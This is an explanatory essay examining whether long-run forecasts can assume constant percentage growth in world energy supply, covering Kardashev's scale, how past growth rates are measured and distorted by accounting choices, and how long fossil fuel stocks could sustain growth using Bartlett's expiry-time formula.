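# Whether Long-Run Forecasts Can Assume Exponential Growth in Energy Supply

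## What the assumption says and where energy supply stands

Many long-run forecasts of the economy, technology or humanity's future in space assume that the world's energy supply will keep growing by a constant percentage each year. Under such exponential growth, supply doubles at regular intervals, however large it already is. Growth of 1% or 2% a year sounds modest, and the assumption has roughly held for the past two centuries. Whether forecasters can rely on it depends mostly on how far ahead they are forecasting.

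The best-known example comes from radio astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a signal from another civilisation would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it, so he had to guess how much power a civilisation might use. He took humanity's consumption, about 4 × 10¹² watts at the time, and assumed it would grow by 1% a year. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) restates his result that humanity's consumption would equal the Sun's whole output after about 3,200 years and the galaxy's after about 5,800.

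Kardashev turned these levels into a scale. A Type I civilisation has energy use near Earth's 1964 level, Type II harnesses the energy of its star, and Type III uses energy on the scale of its galaxy. In *What Kardashev Really Said*, Nielsen (2014) went back to the original wording and pointed out that later writers, starting with Carl Sagan, had raised Type I to 10¹⁶ watts or to all the sunlight striking a planet. The common remark that humanity has not yet reached Type I is true under Sagan's definition, but the world passed Kardashev's own threshold decades ago.

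### Constant percentage growth

If energy supply starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction r each year, it reaches P₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ after t years. The time needed to reach a target P is therefore ln(P/P₀) ÷ ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm. Kardashev's target was 10¹⁴ times his starting point. At 1% annual growth, reaching it would take ln(10¹⁴) ÷ ln(1.01) = 32.2 ÷ 0.00995, or about 3,240 years.

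The size of the target matters surprisingly little here. Make it a thousand times larger and the wait lengthens by only about 700 years. The growth rate matters a great deal: at 2% a year Kardashev's journey takes about 1,630 years, half as long. (His 1% looks low, as it happens. Gurovich tested it against the data since 1965 and found that about 2% fits far better.)

Setting P = 2P₀ in the formula gives the doubling time. For small growth rates, this is about 70 years divided by the percentage rate, so supply doubles in about 70 years at 1% and 35 years at 2%. The table projects today's supply of 19 terawatts (1 TW = 10¹² watts) forward at three growth rates. The middle rate is the average over the past ten years.

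| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 31 TW | 51 TW | 380 TW | 400,000 TW |
| 1.4% | 50 years | 38 TW | 76 TW | 1,200 TW | 21 million TW |
| 2% | 35 years | 51 TW | 138 TW | 7,200 TW | 7.6 billion TW |

The choice of growth rate changes projected energy supply by less than a factor of two over fifty years, but by a factor of nineteen over three hundred. By the thousandth year, projected supply exceeds the roughly 174,000 TW of sunlight that reaches the Earth, even at the lowest rate in the table.

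### Energy, power and what the totals count

Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is a rate, measured in watts, or joules per second. World energy statistics usually come in exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) per year. One exajoule is roughly the heat in 40 million tonnes of hard coal, or 278 terawatt-hours of electricity. Since a year has about 31.6 million seconds, 600 EJ a year equals 19 terawatts (TW). Divided equally among everyone alive, that is about 2,300 watts each, day and night, or some twenty times the power of a human body at rest.

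Most published totals count primary energy, meaning energy as it enters the economy, before losses in engines and power stations. Useful energy is the part that ends up as the motion, heat, light or computation people want. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the standard annual compilation, puts useful energy at a third of primary energy. A petrol car turns 12–30% of the energy in its fuel into motion, while a typical electric car converts 77% of the energy in its electricity.

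Statisticians also measure energy sources inconsistently. For coal, oil and gas, they count the heat in the fuel. For nuclear power, they count the reactor's heat, which they estimate at about three times the electricity it produces. For wind, solar panels and dams, they count only the electricity. Dams generated over 50% more electricity than nuclear stations in 2025, yet the table lists 31 EJ for nuclear and 16 EJ for hydropower.

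Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, argue that primary totals therefore inflate the contribution of fossil fuels and make them look harder to replace than they are, because the heat wasted by combustion engines doesn't need to be replaced. They seem right. When a driver swaps a petrol car for an electric one running on solar power, primary energy falls while the driving stays the same. The Energy Institute itself, in a passage that Evans and Nam quote, expects primary energy demand to decrease as the world electrifies. A forecast of steady growth in primary energy could thus fail within decades while useful energy goes on growing. Primary energy is the figure needed to estimate how long fuel will last, and useful energy is the one needed to estimate how much work the economy can do.

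### Stocks and flows

Coal, oil, gas and uranium are finite stocks, so each tonne used leaves less. Sunlight and wind are flows, which arrive at a rate that does not depend on how much people collect. Neither can support constant percentage growth forever. Growing use eventually exhausts a stock, while use of a flow can continue indefinitely but cannot exceed the rate at which it arrives.

Estimates of how much fuel is left depend on the definition used. Reserves are the fuel in known deposits that companies can extract at a profit with present technology and prices. Resources are all the fuel that geologists think exists and that someone might one day extract. Some agencies include reserves in the resource figure and others don't, so two tables with the same heading may not be comparable. The ultimately recoverable resource is all the fuel that anyone will ever extract, including what people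 have already burned. Long-run forecasters need this figure, but nobody can know it until extraction has ended.

Fuel moves between these categories without any change in the rock. For example, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made American shale gas profitable to extract, and US gas production rose from 740 billion cubic metres in 2015 to 1,074 billion in 2025. A forecaster who had treated earlier reserves as the whole stock would have badly underestimated supply. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count every resource as certain to be extracted.

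### Where supply stood in 2025

The Energy Institute puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 EJ, the first year above 600 EJ. Fossil fuels provided 86.2% of it, their lowest share on record.

| Source | 2024 (EJ) | 2025 (EJ) | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 199.0 | 201.0 | 33.5% |
| Coal | 165.4 | 166.0 | 27.7% |
| Natural gas | 148.7 | 150.7 | 25.1% |
| Renewables other than hydropower | 32.2 | 35.5 | 5.9% |
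| Nuclear | 30.7 | 31.0 | 5.2% |
| Hydropower | 16.1 | 16.1 | 2.7% |
| Total | 592.2 | 600.3 | 100% |

Every energy source reached an all-time high. Renewables grew by about 10% and added more than any single fossil fuel, but oil, coal and gas together still supplied over half of the increase. Coal shows the risk of calling a peak too early. Its 2014 level had looked like a possible maximum, but Evans and Nam note that the world burned 2.8% more coal in 2025 than in 2014.

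The published growth rate for 2024 is 1.7%, but dividing the 2024 total by the 2023 total gives 1.4%. The rates differ because 2024 was a leap year and the Energy Institute corrects for the extra day. The average over the past ten years, 1.4%, needs no such correction.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives a larger total than the Energy Institute because it includes firewood, other solid biomass and waste, while the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports growth of 1.3%, and Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the agency's total as 655 EJ. The same fossil fuels would make up about 79% of that total. Neither count is wrong, but taking the starting level from one and the growth rate from the other is a mistake that is hard to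 spot afterwards.

No full-year figure for 2026 exists yet, and it will be unusual because war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping in late February. In August, the IEA expected world oil demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day over the year, out of roughly 103 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption* (2026). That drop alone would cut total energy supply by about half a percent, though the crisis has interrupted gas exports too.

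### Decades, centuries, and without end

"Can energy supply keep growing exponentially?" is really three questions, and people often run them together.

Whether energy supply keeps growing exponentially over decades depends on prices, politics and how fast companies can build, and a steady growth rate can end quickly. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before the 1973 oil shock and by 2.2% a year after it, then fell from 1979 and took ten years to recover. The Energy Institute calculates that if the earlier rate had continued, the world would have reached its 2025 level of oil use by the mid-1980s. The current shock may have a smaller effect. Beer (2026) reports in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that four of the five scenarios in the IEA's November outlook have only incremental reductions in fossil demand. Recent growth in energy supply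 has also been uneven across countries. China accounted for 57% of the world's increase between 2015 and 2025, while supply in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shrank slightly.

The best argument for several more decades of growth is that the rest of the world could catch up with American energy use. The average American uses 270 gigajoules (GJ, a billion joules) a year, against a world average of about 73. Bringing everyone now alive up to the American level would take 3.7 times today's supply, which would take about 65 years to reach at 2% annual growth, or a little over 90 at the recent 1.4%. After that, growth would have to come from a larger population or from people using more energy than Americans do now.

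Over centuries, energy supply depends on physical limits rather than the details of today's fuel markets. One limit is the flow of sunlight. Another is waste heat, because nearly all the energy we use becomes heat that the Earth must radiate into space.

Kardashev's larger numbers bear on whether growth can continue without end. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere (2024)* separates two assumptions in his scale, growth in energy use and growth in spatial reach, and allows that growth may instead slow to zero. His galactic figure of 5,800 years fails on spatial reach. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a civilisation that set out today could not reach most of its stars in that time even at the speed of light. Exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely under the light-speed limit, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

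Much of the argument over the assumption comes from people answering different questions. Physicists who see a near limit are mostly thinking in centuries. *Waste Heat and Habitability (2024)* takes 2% as the average growth rate since 1800 and concludes that consumption would rise by orders of magnitude within hundreds of years. (Its own starting figure for 1800 implies something closer to 1.5%, which lengthens each tenfold rise from about 115 years to about 155 but doesn't change the conclusion.) Economists who expect substitution answer that scarcity raises prices, which push people towards other fuels and more efficient machines long before a stock runs out. Some add that output can grow without more energy, a dispute that belongs with technology forecasts. Writers who blame stagnation on policy attribute flat or falling energy use per person in rich countries to regulation, above all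 of nuclear power, while others attribute it to saturation or efficiency. Depletion pessimists think the stocks will run out within a lifetime and industrial society will collapse as a result. Richard Duncan, an extreme case, proposed in 1989 that industrial civilisation would last about a hundred years from 1930, which looks unlikely with every energy source at a record.

Setting or judging the assumption takes several steps, each of which needs a number from the one before. The first step is to find the past growth rate. The second is to estimate how long fossil fuels could support that rate, and the third is to estimate when their production is likely to stop growing, which happens well before they run out. The next steps are to estimate how fast other sources can take over and when fusion might join them. These estimates give a total energy supply that can be checked against sunlight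 and waste heat and then used in a technology forecast.

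## Measuring the past growth rate

The average growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two measurements, divided by the number of years between them. For example, according to the foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, world energy demand has grown sixfold over the past 75 years. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and dividing that by 75 gives 2.4% a year.

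Growth rates are easy to calculate, so people who report different rates have usually chosen different inputs. They may cover different regions or years, count different fuels, or measure energy per person instead of total energy.

### Region and period

The highest long-run growth rate in common use comes from US data. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy plotted US energy use from 1650 to 2009 and found growth of 2.9% a year. For his own extrapolation he lowered this to 2.3%, a convenient rate because it makes energy use grow tenfold every century. Most of the 2.9% is population growth. The population grew from about 50,000 colonists in 1650 to 307 million Americans in 2009, or 2.4% a year.

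Total energy use is population times use per person, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Daniel Schroeder's *Nineteenth Century Americans Used a Lot of Energy* (2022) breaks the 200-fold rise in US energy use between 1800 and 2000 into a 50-fold rise in population and a fourfold rise in use per person. That is about 2.0% a year from population and 0.7% from use per person. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. According to Visualizing Energy's *United States energy history in two charts*, US energy use rose eighteenfold from 1800 to 1900, but only about tenfold from 1900 to 2000.

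World figures before 1965 are harder to find. Schroeder's comparison of regions, which uses a series by the historian Paolo Malanima, shows that North Americans in 1820 used about seven times the world average per person. *Energy Transitions in U.S. History, 1800–2019* (Suits, Matteson and Moyer, 2020) estimates that Americans in the early 1800s used roughly 4 kilowatts each, which puts the world average at about 0.57 kilowatts. At that rate, a little over a billion people would have used 0.6 TW. Going from 0.6 TW to today's 19 TW in 205 years takes growth of 1.7% a year. This is a crude estimate, but it is close to the 1.5% implied by the 1800 figure in *Waste Heat and Habitability*.

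| Region and measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, total | 1650–2009 | 2.9% |
| United States, total | 1800–1900 | 2.9% |
| United States, total | 1900–2000 | 2.3% |
| United States, per person | 1800–2000 | 0.7% |
| World, total | 1820–2025 | 1.7% |
| World, per person | 1820–2025 | 0.7% |
| World, total | 1950–2025 | 2.4% |
| World, total | 2015–2025 | 1.4% |

World energy supply grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War, and forecasters who extrapolated from that growth overshot. Gurovich points out that Kardashev's 1964 paper also cited a projection, from Palmer Putnam's book *Energy in the Future*, of 3–4% growth a year for the next sixty years. Starting from the 4.95 TW that Gurovich gives for 1965, supply growing at those rates would have reached 28–50 TW by 2024. Actual supply that year was about 20 TW on the same accounting.

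Single years are even less reliable. For 2025, the Energy Institute published a world growth rate of 1.7% and the IEA published 1.3%. They disagree more about China. BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026) gives the Energy Institute's figure as 2.4%, while the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) gives 1.7%. The IEA report attributes part of the world's slowdown to milder weather. Over ten years, the two organizations agree on 1.4% for the world. That is probably the best starting rate for a forecast of the next few decades, and the two-century average of 1.5–1.7% is reasonable for longer forecasts.

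### The Henry Adams curve

Some writers think the recent rate is low because something went wrong in the 1970s. The computer scientist and futurist J. Storrs Hall argues this in his self-published 2018 book *Where Is My Flying Car?* He starts from the historian Henry Adams's estimate, made in the early 1900s, that the power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

Doubling every ten years is growth of about 7% a year, or a 64-fold rise over sixty years. Adams measured useful power, so his figure includes gains from better engines. He estimated that the power obtained from each tonne of coal rose three- or fourfold over the period, so the tonnage must have grown only about 18-fold, or 4.8% a year.

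Hall extended the 7% growth rate into a three-century trend, which he named the Henry Adams curve. He split it into 3% from population growth, 2% from efficiency and 2% from greater energy use per person. American energy use per person roughly followed his 2% line until the 1970s, then stopped rising. Hall argues that energy-intensive technologies such as flying cars stalled as a result.

The 7% total includes growth in population and efficiency as well as in energy use per person, and readers have confused these. The economist Robin Hanson writes on his blog Overcoming Bias that Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy per person if the pre-1970 trend had continued. Fifty years of growth at 7% gives that factor of 30, but Hall's 2% per person gives a factor of only 2.7, or about 7 if efficiency is included to get useful energy.

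Even the 2% is too high. In *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022), Schroeder goes back to the data and finds a long plateau at about 4 kilowatts per person through the 1800s, a lurching climb between 1897 and 1973, and a peak of 12 kilowatts in 1979. Since then use has drifted down to about 10. Growth during the climb averaged 1.4% a year, and over any longer period it was slower. He has three complaints about the way Hall and others have drawn this history:

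- The older US government data leave out early energy sources, including feed for draft animals, wind for sailing ships and water for mills. Before 1850 they count only firewood. Suits and colleagues added the missing sources and got totals about a third higher for the early 1800s. Leaving them out makes the starting point look lower and the rise longer.
- Hall's graph starts at 2 kilowatts instead of zero, which more than doubles the apparent rise. A similar graph by Planet Money, a programme on the US public radio network NPR, made a threefold increase look eightfold.
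- The smooth curve on Hall's graph isn't a plain exponential. Hall added a constant 2.5 kilowatts to a curve growing at 2%. At 4 kilowatts, only the remaining 1.5 are growing, so the total grows by 0.75% a year. At 12 kilowatts it grows by about 1.6%.

According to Schroeder, Hall defends the constant by arguing that firewood shouldn't count as a source of energy. This is partly reasonable if the aim is to measure mechanical work, since open fireplaces lost most of their heat up the chimney. But people burned wood for heat, so the part that warmed the room was useful energy. Excluding all firewood makes the later growth look steadier than it was.

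Even so, the flattening remains. A threefold rise in under eighty years ended in the 1970s, either because of policy or because people had as much energy as they wanted. The cause matters for forecasts because if policy ended the growth, a change of policy could restart it.

Hall blames regulation and culture. He says regulators raised the cost of nuclear power about tenfold and froze the industry, and that a prosperous public came to take growth for granted. The economist Noah Smith, in a review in Asia Times, agrees that the energy plateau held back physical technology, but he thinks opposition to building on open land did more damage than fear of energy. He also doubts that more reactors would have made energy cheap. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and electricity there costs 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 18 cents in the United States.

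A simpler explanation, given in the Planet Money piece that Michigan Public (2013) carried, is that the oil and gas price shock of the 1970s ended the rise in energy use per person, and improving efficiency kept it from climbing afterwards. In *The Energy-Economy Connection Is Complex* (2025), Schroeder adds saturation as a cause. By the 1980s most American households that wanted a car and large appliances had them, and people spent more of their extra income on services that need little energy. American companies also moved some metal production and other heavy industry abroad. Counting the energy used to make imported goods raises recent US use noticeably, though by much less than the economy grew over the same years.

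The price shock fits the timing best, but it can't be the whole explanation, because use per person stayed below its 1979 peak after oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s. Saturation and efficiency better explain why the plateau has lasted half a century and why energy use has levelled off in other rich countries with different nuclear policies. Regulation may still have contributed, since nobody can observe how Americans would have used much cheaper electricity. New uses could also end the plateau. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* ranks US demand growth in 2025 as the second-highest since 2000, excluding rebounds after recessions, and attributes half of the growth in US electricity use to data centres.

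Murphy came to doubt that his US series followed a smooth exponential. In a follow-up on Do the Math, he fitted two other curves to it. One was a logistic curve, which starts exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling, in this case 4.4 TW. The other peaked in 2009 and then fell. Both matched recent decades far better than 3% growth did, but there was not yet enough data to tell which was right. US energy supply was about 3 TW when he wrote and still is.

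### How accounting changes the rate

Until 2024 the Energy Institute converted electricity from nuclear power, dams, wind and sunlight into the fossil fuel that power stations would have burned to generate the same amount. This is the substitution method. In practice, statisticians divided the electricity by about 0.4, the typical efficiency of a fossil power station. The Energy Institute has since switched to the counting rules described earlier, known as the physical energy content method. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, give an example for 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity:

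| Source of 100 TWh of electricity | Substitution method | Physical energy content |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 300 TWh | 300 TWh |
| Solar panels | 250 TWh | 100 TWh |
| Nuclear | 250 TWh | 300 TWh |

The choice of accounting method affects growth rates as well as totals, and its effect gets larger as wind and solar expand. Wind and solar generated about 20 EJ of electricity in 2025, roughly five times as much as in 2015. That increase is 16 EJ under the physical method and 40 EJ under the substitution method. As a result, world energy supply grew 1.4% a year over the decade under the physical method and about 1.7% under the substitution method. Since 1965 the difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, because wind and solar were tiny for most of that time.

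Another problem with the substitution method is that its conversion factor changes over long periods. Fossil power stations were only about 10% efficient in 1920, so each unit of electricity from a dam would have counted as ten units of primary energy. The same unit would count as two and a half now. Anyone comparing totals a century apart has to check whether part of the difference comes from the change in the factor.

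### A straight line fits as well as an exponential

Even with a single consistent series, the data may not show whether growth is exponential. Gurovich fitted a straight line and an exponential to 60 annual world totals, from 1965 to 2024. The best-fitting line rises by 0.244 TW a year, and the best-fitting exponential grows by 2.01% a year. Each accounts for 98.7% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.987). He also estimated how well each would predict new data, and the difference between their scores was well within its margin of error.

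A line and an exponential can fit the data equally well because the percentage growth rate has been falling. An increase of 0.244 TW was 4.9% of supply in 1965 but only 1.2% in 2024. The fitted annual rate of 2.01% is between the fast early growth and the slow recent growth. Extrapolating backwards from the 2024 total at that rate gives 6.2 TW for 1965, a quarter more than the actual 4.95 TW.

Gurovich's accounting has an error. He gives 20.16 TW for 2024 and says that his series counts energy directly, without fossil-fuel equivalents. But 20.16 TW is 636 EJ a year, and the Energy Institute's total for 2024 is 592 EJ, or about 18.7 TW. He took his data from Our World in Data, which used the substitution method, counting renewables as fossil-fuel equivalents, according to its documentation and its *Primary energy consumption* (2024).

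Dividing 2024's hydropower (16 EJ) and its wind and solar power (about 17 EJ) by 0.4 adds 49 or 50 EJ to the Energy Institute's total. Converting nuclear power in the same way subtracts about 5 EJ. The net addition is about 44 EJ, which matches the gap between the Energy Institute's total and his. He cites the IEA's figure of about 20 TW in support, but its match with his total is a coincidence, because the IEA also counts firewood and waste.

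Gurovich ran a check using what he believed was the substitution method and got 7.66 TW for 1965. That figure can't be right, because the extra 2.7 TW would have required nuclear plants, dams and other non-fossil sources to generate about 16,000 TWh that year, half of all the electricity the world generates today. The mislabelling probably doesn't change his main finding, since the accounting method makes little difference over sixty years, but it means that 20.16 TW overstates the energy physically flowing through the economy by about 7%.

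He also argues that falls in energy use, as in 2009 and 2020, refute exponential growth, because (1 + r)ᵗ rises every year whenever r is positive. But a straight line with a positive slope also rises every year, so the same falls would refute linear growth too. People who project 2% growth mean a trend with scatter around it, and Gurovich's own fitting method assumes such scatter. His better point is that years of strong growth tend to follow each other, with a correlation of 0.35 between one year's growth and the next. By a standard correction, 60 points with that correlation hold about as much information as 29 independent ones, so the true uncertainty is wider than his ±0.03 percentage points.

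A lasting fall in the percentage growth rate would be evidence against exponential growth, and there are signs of one. On the Energy Institute's current accounting, the world added about 0.25 TW a year over the past decade, close to its average since 1965. Growth of 2% a year would have added about 0.35 TW a year. The gap is smaller on the older accounting, where the world added 0.32 TW a year and 2% growth would have added 0.38 TW. Ten years is a short period, and it includes a pandemic, so this is only weak evidence for linear growth.

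The choice of curve makes little difference at first but a large one by 2100. Starting from Gurovich's 20.16 TW in 2024, the line gives 20.16 + 0.244t TW after t years, and the exponential gives 20.16 × e^(0.0201t) TW. By 2100, the line reaches about 39 TW and the exponential about 93 TW.

| Year | Straight line | 2.01% exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 27 TW | 34 TW |
| 2100 | 39 TW | 93 TW |
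| 2200 | 63 TW | 690 TW |
| 2500 | 136 TW | 290,000 TW |

The exponential forecast exceeds all the sunlight that reaches the Earth from about 2475, while the linear forecast is still less than a thousandth of that sunlight in 2500. Correcting the starting value to 18.7 TW lowers the exponential forecast for 2100 only from 93 to 86 TW, but also using the past decade's growth rate of 1.4% lowers it to 54 TW. An error in the rate therefore changes the forecast far more than an error in the starting level, and the choice between linear and exponential growth matters more than either. Sixty years of data are not enough to make that choice for a forecast that runs for centuries.

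### What electrification does to the trend

Past growth in primary energy may also be a poor guide to the coming decades because electrification changes how much of it people can use. Primary energy equals useful energy divided by the efficiency of conversion, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of useful energy minus that of efficiency. Today about a third of the 600 EJ, or 200 EJ, becomes useful. If useful energy grows by 2% a year, it will double to 400 EJ in 35 years. If efficiency rises from a third to a half in that time, primary energy will grow by only 0.8% a year, to 800 EJ. If efficiency reaches two-thirds, primary energy won't grow.

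Electrification could bring about such a rise in efficiency. Electric cars waste far less energy than petrol ones, and solar power is two to three times as efficient as thermal power, according to Phil MacDonald of the think tank Ember in his foreword to the Energy Institute's review. World electricity demand has already been growing twice as fast as total energy demand, at 2.8% a year over the past decade, and the IEA partly attributes the slower growth in China's energy demand in 2025 to renewables replacing less efficient coal. Electrification could go much further, since Evans and Nam put electricity at around 22% of the energy that reaches final users worldwide.

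Conversion efficiency can rise from a third to at most about 100%. That threefold gain could supply about 55 years of 2% annual growth in useful energy. Heat pumps extend this a little because they deliver more heat than the electricity they consume. Once these gains run out, primary energy has to grow as fast as useful energy.

### Common errors and how to spot them

- Applying one country's rate to the world. Running the rate backwards exposes this. At 2.9% a year, today's 19 TW shrinks to 0.05 TW in 1820, or about 50 watts for each person alive, less than half of what a resting human body uses.
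- Joining two series that count differently. The total jumps where they meet, with no event to explain it. US energy use per person leaps in 1850 in the older data because the underlying study changes there. Similarly, putting the Energy Institute's 600 EJ for 2025 after Gurovich's 636 EJ for 2024 would show a fall of nearly 6% in a record year.
- Leaving out firewood and animal feed. The early totals come out close to zero, and growth looks explosive, in a period when most people heated their homes with wood.
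- Choosing flattering end years. The rate changes a lot when either end moves by a decade.
- Confusing total, per-person and useful energy. The parts don't add up to the whole. Population growth plus growth in use per person should equal growth in the total.
- Reading growth off the height of a graph. The ratio between two heights doesn't match the ratio between the numbers. On a logarithmic scale, constant percentage growth makes a straight line, and an exponential with a constant added to it bends.
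- Trusting a curve because it fits. A different curve often fits just as well, or the curve fails when fitted to the first forty years and used to predict the last twenty.

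## Working out how long fossil fuels could support growth

Coal, oil and gas supplied about 518 of the world's 600 EJ in 2025. For energy supply to keep growing at 1.4% or 2% a year, either these fuels must grow at the same rate or other sources must grow much faster. How long fossil fuels could keep up depends on how much is left, how quickly people burn it and how much they can burn within climate limits. Estimates of the remaining coal differ by a factor of eighteen, but this matters less than the size of the gap suggests.

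### How much is left

Germany's geological survey, the BGR, publishes the fullest regular count of fossil fuels. *BGR Energy Study 2017* (Andruleit, Blumenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the energy content of each fuel's reserves and resources at the end of 2016, and the carbon dioxide (CO2) that burning them would release. Its resource figures exclude reserves, so a forecaster can add the two.

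| Fuel | Reserves (EJ) | Resources (EJ) | CO2 from reserves (billion tonnes) | CO2 from resources (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 10,074 | 18,721 | 834 | 1,682 |
| Natural gas | 7,471 | 32,344 | 419 | 1,371 |
| Coal | 21,374 | 490,659 | 2,045 | 46,749 |
| Total | 38,918 | 541,724 | 3,298 | 49,803 |

The BGR has since updated its count, and total reserves have barely changed. Leipzig University's *Supplies of Fossil and Nuclear Fuels* cites the BGR's 2023 study, which put reserves at the end of 2022 at 254 billion tonnes of oil (around 10,600 EJ) and about 1,000 billion tonnes of coal (roughly 20,000 EJ). The world burned close to 3,000 EJ of fossil fuel in the six years between the two counts.

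The Leipzig page also repeats an old figure for oil. It gives 689 billion tonnes for reserves and resources together, the same total as in the 2017 study, whereas BGR's *Crude Oil* gives 752 billion tonnes for 2022.

The Global Energy Assessment, a large international review from 2012, put coal resources at 291,000–435,000 EJ, somewhat below the BGR's figure. But it counted 20,100–67,100 EJ of unconventional gas (gas in shale, tight rock and coal seams) as reserves. The BGR's table lists less than 300 EJ of shale gas and coal-seam gas as reserves, and includes tight gas with conventional gas. Most of the disagreement is over how much of the gas would be profitable to extract, not whether it exists. *Implications of "peak oil" for atmospheric CO2 and climate* (2007) notes that estimates are larger when the estimators assume very high prices or big advances in extraction.

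Estimates differ most for coal. *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014) cites an estimate that only 28,100 EJ of coal is ultimately recoverable, which includes proven and less certain reserves but excludes coal already burned. The BGR's reserves and resources total 512,000 EJ. The lower estimate covers only coal with a reasonable prospect of being mined, while the BGR counts resources in full.

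Agreement between sources can also mislead when they share data. India's Ministry of Coal (2024) reproduces an Energy Institute table that puts world coal reserves at 1,074 billion tonnes, close to the BGR's figure. The table's source note cites the BGR's 2021 study, so the two figures are partly the same estimate. According to the Leipzig page, the Energy Institute has since dropped reserves from its annual review.

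Coal tonnages also need care, because a tonne of lignite holds much less energy than a tonne of hard coal and the boundary between the two is a convention. *An assessement of global energy resource economic potentials* (2012) sets it at 16.5 GJ per tonne.

Coal dominates all of these estimates except those with generous figures for gas. It makes up 55% of the BGR's fossil reserves and 91% of its resources. Coal stayed where it formed, in seams on every continent, while oil and gas moved through rock and collected in large amounts only where something trapped them. Unlike the other fuels, conventional oil has slightly smaller resources than reserves. Companies have searched for it so thoroughly that they have probably found most of it.

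### Why reserves grow while people burn them

In BGR's *Energy Study. Reserves, Resources and Availability of Energy Resources 2013* (2013), total reserves, including a little uranium, were 39,910 EJ at the end of 2012. By the end of 2016, after about 2,000 EJ of extraction, they were 39,530 EJ.

Total reserves had changed in between. BGR's *Energy Study 2014. Reserves, Resources and Availability of Energy Resources* (2014) recorded a drop of almost 6% in a single year, even though oil and gas reserves had grown, because BGR had re-evaluated coal and nuclear fuel. The drop was more than four times what the world extracted in a year, so reassessment can change the total far more than extraction does.

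Since the mid-1980s, the world has extracted more oil than it discovered in almost every year, yet conventional oil reserves have risen almost continuously. Andruleit and colleagues attribute most of this growth to fields that companies had already found. Companies listed in the United States can generally report only oil they are about 90% sure of extracting, so first estimates tend to be low. Later drilling, better equipment or higher prices then let companies count more of a field's oil as reserves. These additions slow as a field matures, so they can't continue forever.

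Some of the growth in reserves is less reliable. World reserves of extra-heavy oil almost doubled in 2016, to 42 billion tonnes, because Venezuela raised the share of its oil it expected to recover to 21% and the BGR changed the factor it uses to convert barrels to tonnes. Venezuela's output of this oil stayed at 59 million tonnes a year. At that rate, extracting those reserves would take about 700 years.

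The geologist Friedrich-Wilhelm Wellmer argues that reserves behave like warehouse stock. *Fossile Energieträger* (2024), a literature survey by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), quotes him as noting that the ratio of reserves to annual consumption has a typical value for each material, about 45 years for oil and 20–25 years for zinc and lead. These values had held steady or improved for fifty years without any shortage. Companies look for enough to cover the next few decades and have little reason to pay for more.

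Reserve figures are a poor measure of the whole stock. The Leipzig page compares 254 billion tonnes of oil reserves with annual consumption of 4.4 billion and concludes that the reserves will run out this century. In 1980, dividing reserves by annual consumption gave about thirty years. Reserves are more useful as a lower bound, since that much fuel is almost certainly there and worth extracting.

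### The expiry time

Suppose the world uses P exajoules of a fuel this year and its use grows at a rate r. After t years, annual use is P × eʳᵗ. Adding up all the use from now until year T gives (P/r) × (eʳᵀ − 1). The fuel runs out when this equals the stock S. Solving for T gives the expiry time:

T = (1/r) × ln(1 + rS/P)

The physicist Albert Bartlett popularised this formula in a 1978 paper in the *American Journal of Physics*, "Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis". He was answering assurances that American coal would last for 500 years or more, which were true only if annual use never rose. With no growth, the expiry time is S/P, the reserves-to-production ratio that agencies publish.

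Present fossil fuel reserves are about 40,000 EJ, and the world used 518 EJ of fossil fuel in 2025, so S/P is 77 years. At 2% growth, rS/P is 1.54 and the expiry time is ln(2.54)/0.02, or 47 years. For a stock of 500,000 EJ, which is over twelve times larger, S/P is about 970 years, but the expiry time at 2% growth is about 150 years, only about three times as long.

The table adds the sourced estimates. Its third row combines the BGR's oil and gas with the low estimate for coal.

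| Stock | Size (EJ) | No growth | 1.4% growth | 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure for reserves | 40,000 | 77 years | 52 years | 47 years |
| BGR reserves | 38,918 | 75 years | 51 years | 46 years |
| BGR oil and gas, low coal estimate | 97,000 | 187 years | 92 years | 78 years |
| Round figure for all fossil fuel | 500,000 | 965 years | 191 years | 151 years |
| BGR reserves and resources | 580,642 | 1,121 years | 201 years | 158 years |

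Once a stock is large, doubling it extends its life by only about one doubling time of consumption, or 35 years at 2% growth. Disagreement over the size of the coal stock therefore matters less than it seems. Cutting the coal estimate by a factor of eighteen roughly halves the expiry time at 2% growth, from 158 years to 78. The Global Energy Assessment's lowest and highest totals, about 405,000 and 695,000 EJ, would last 141 and 166 years at the same growth rate.

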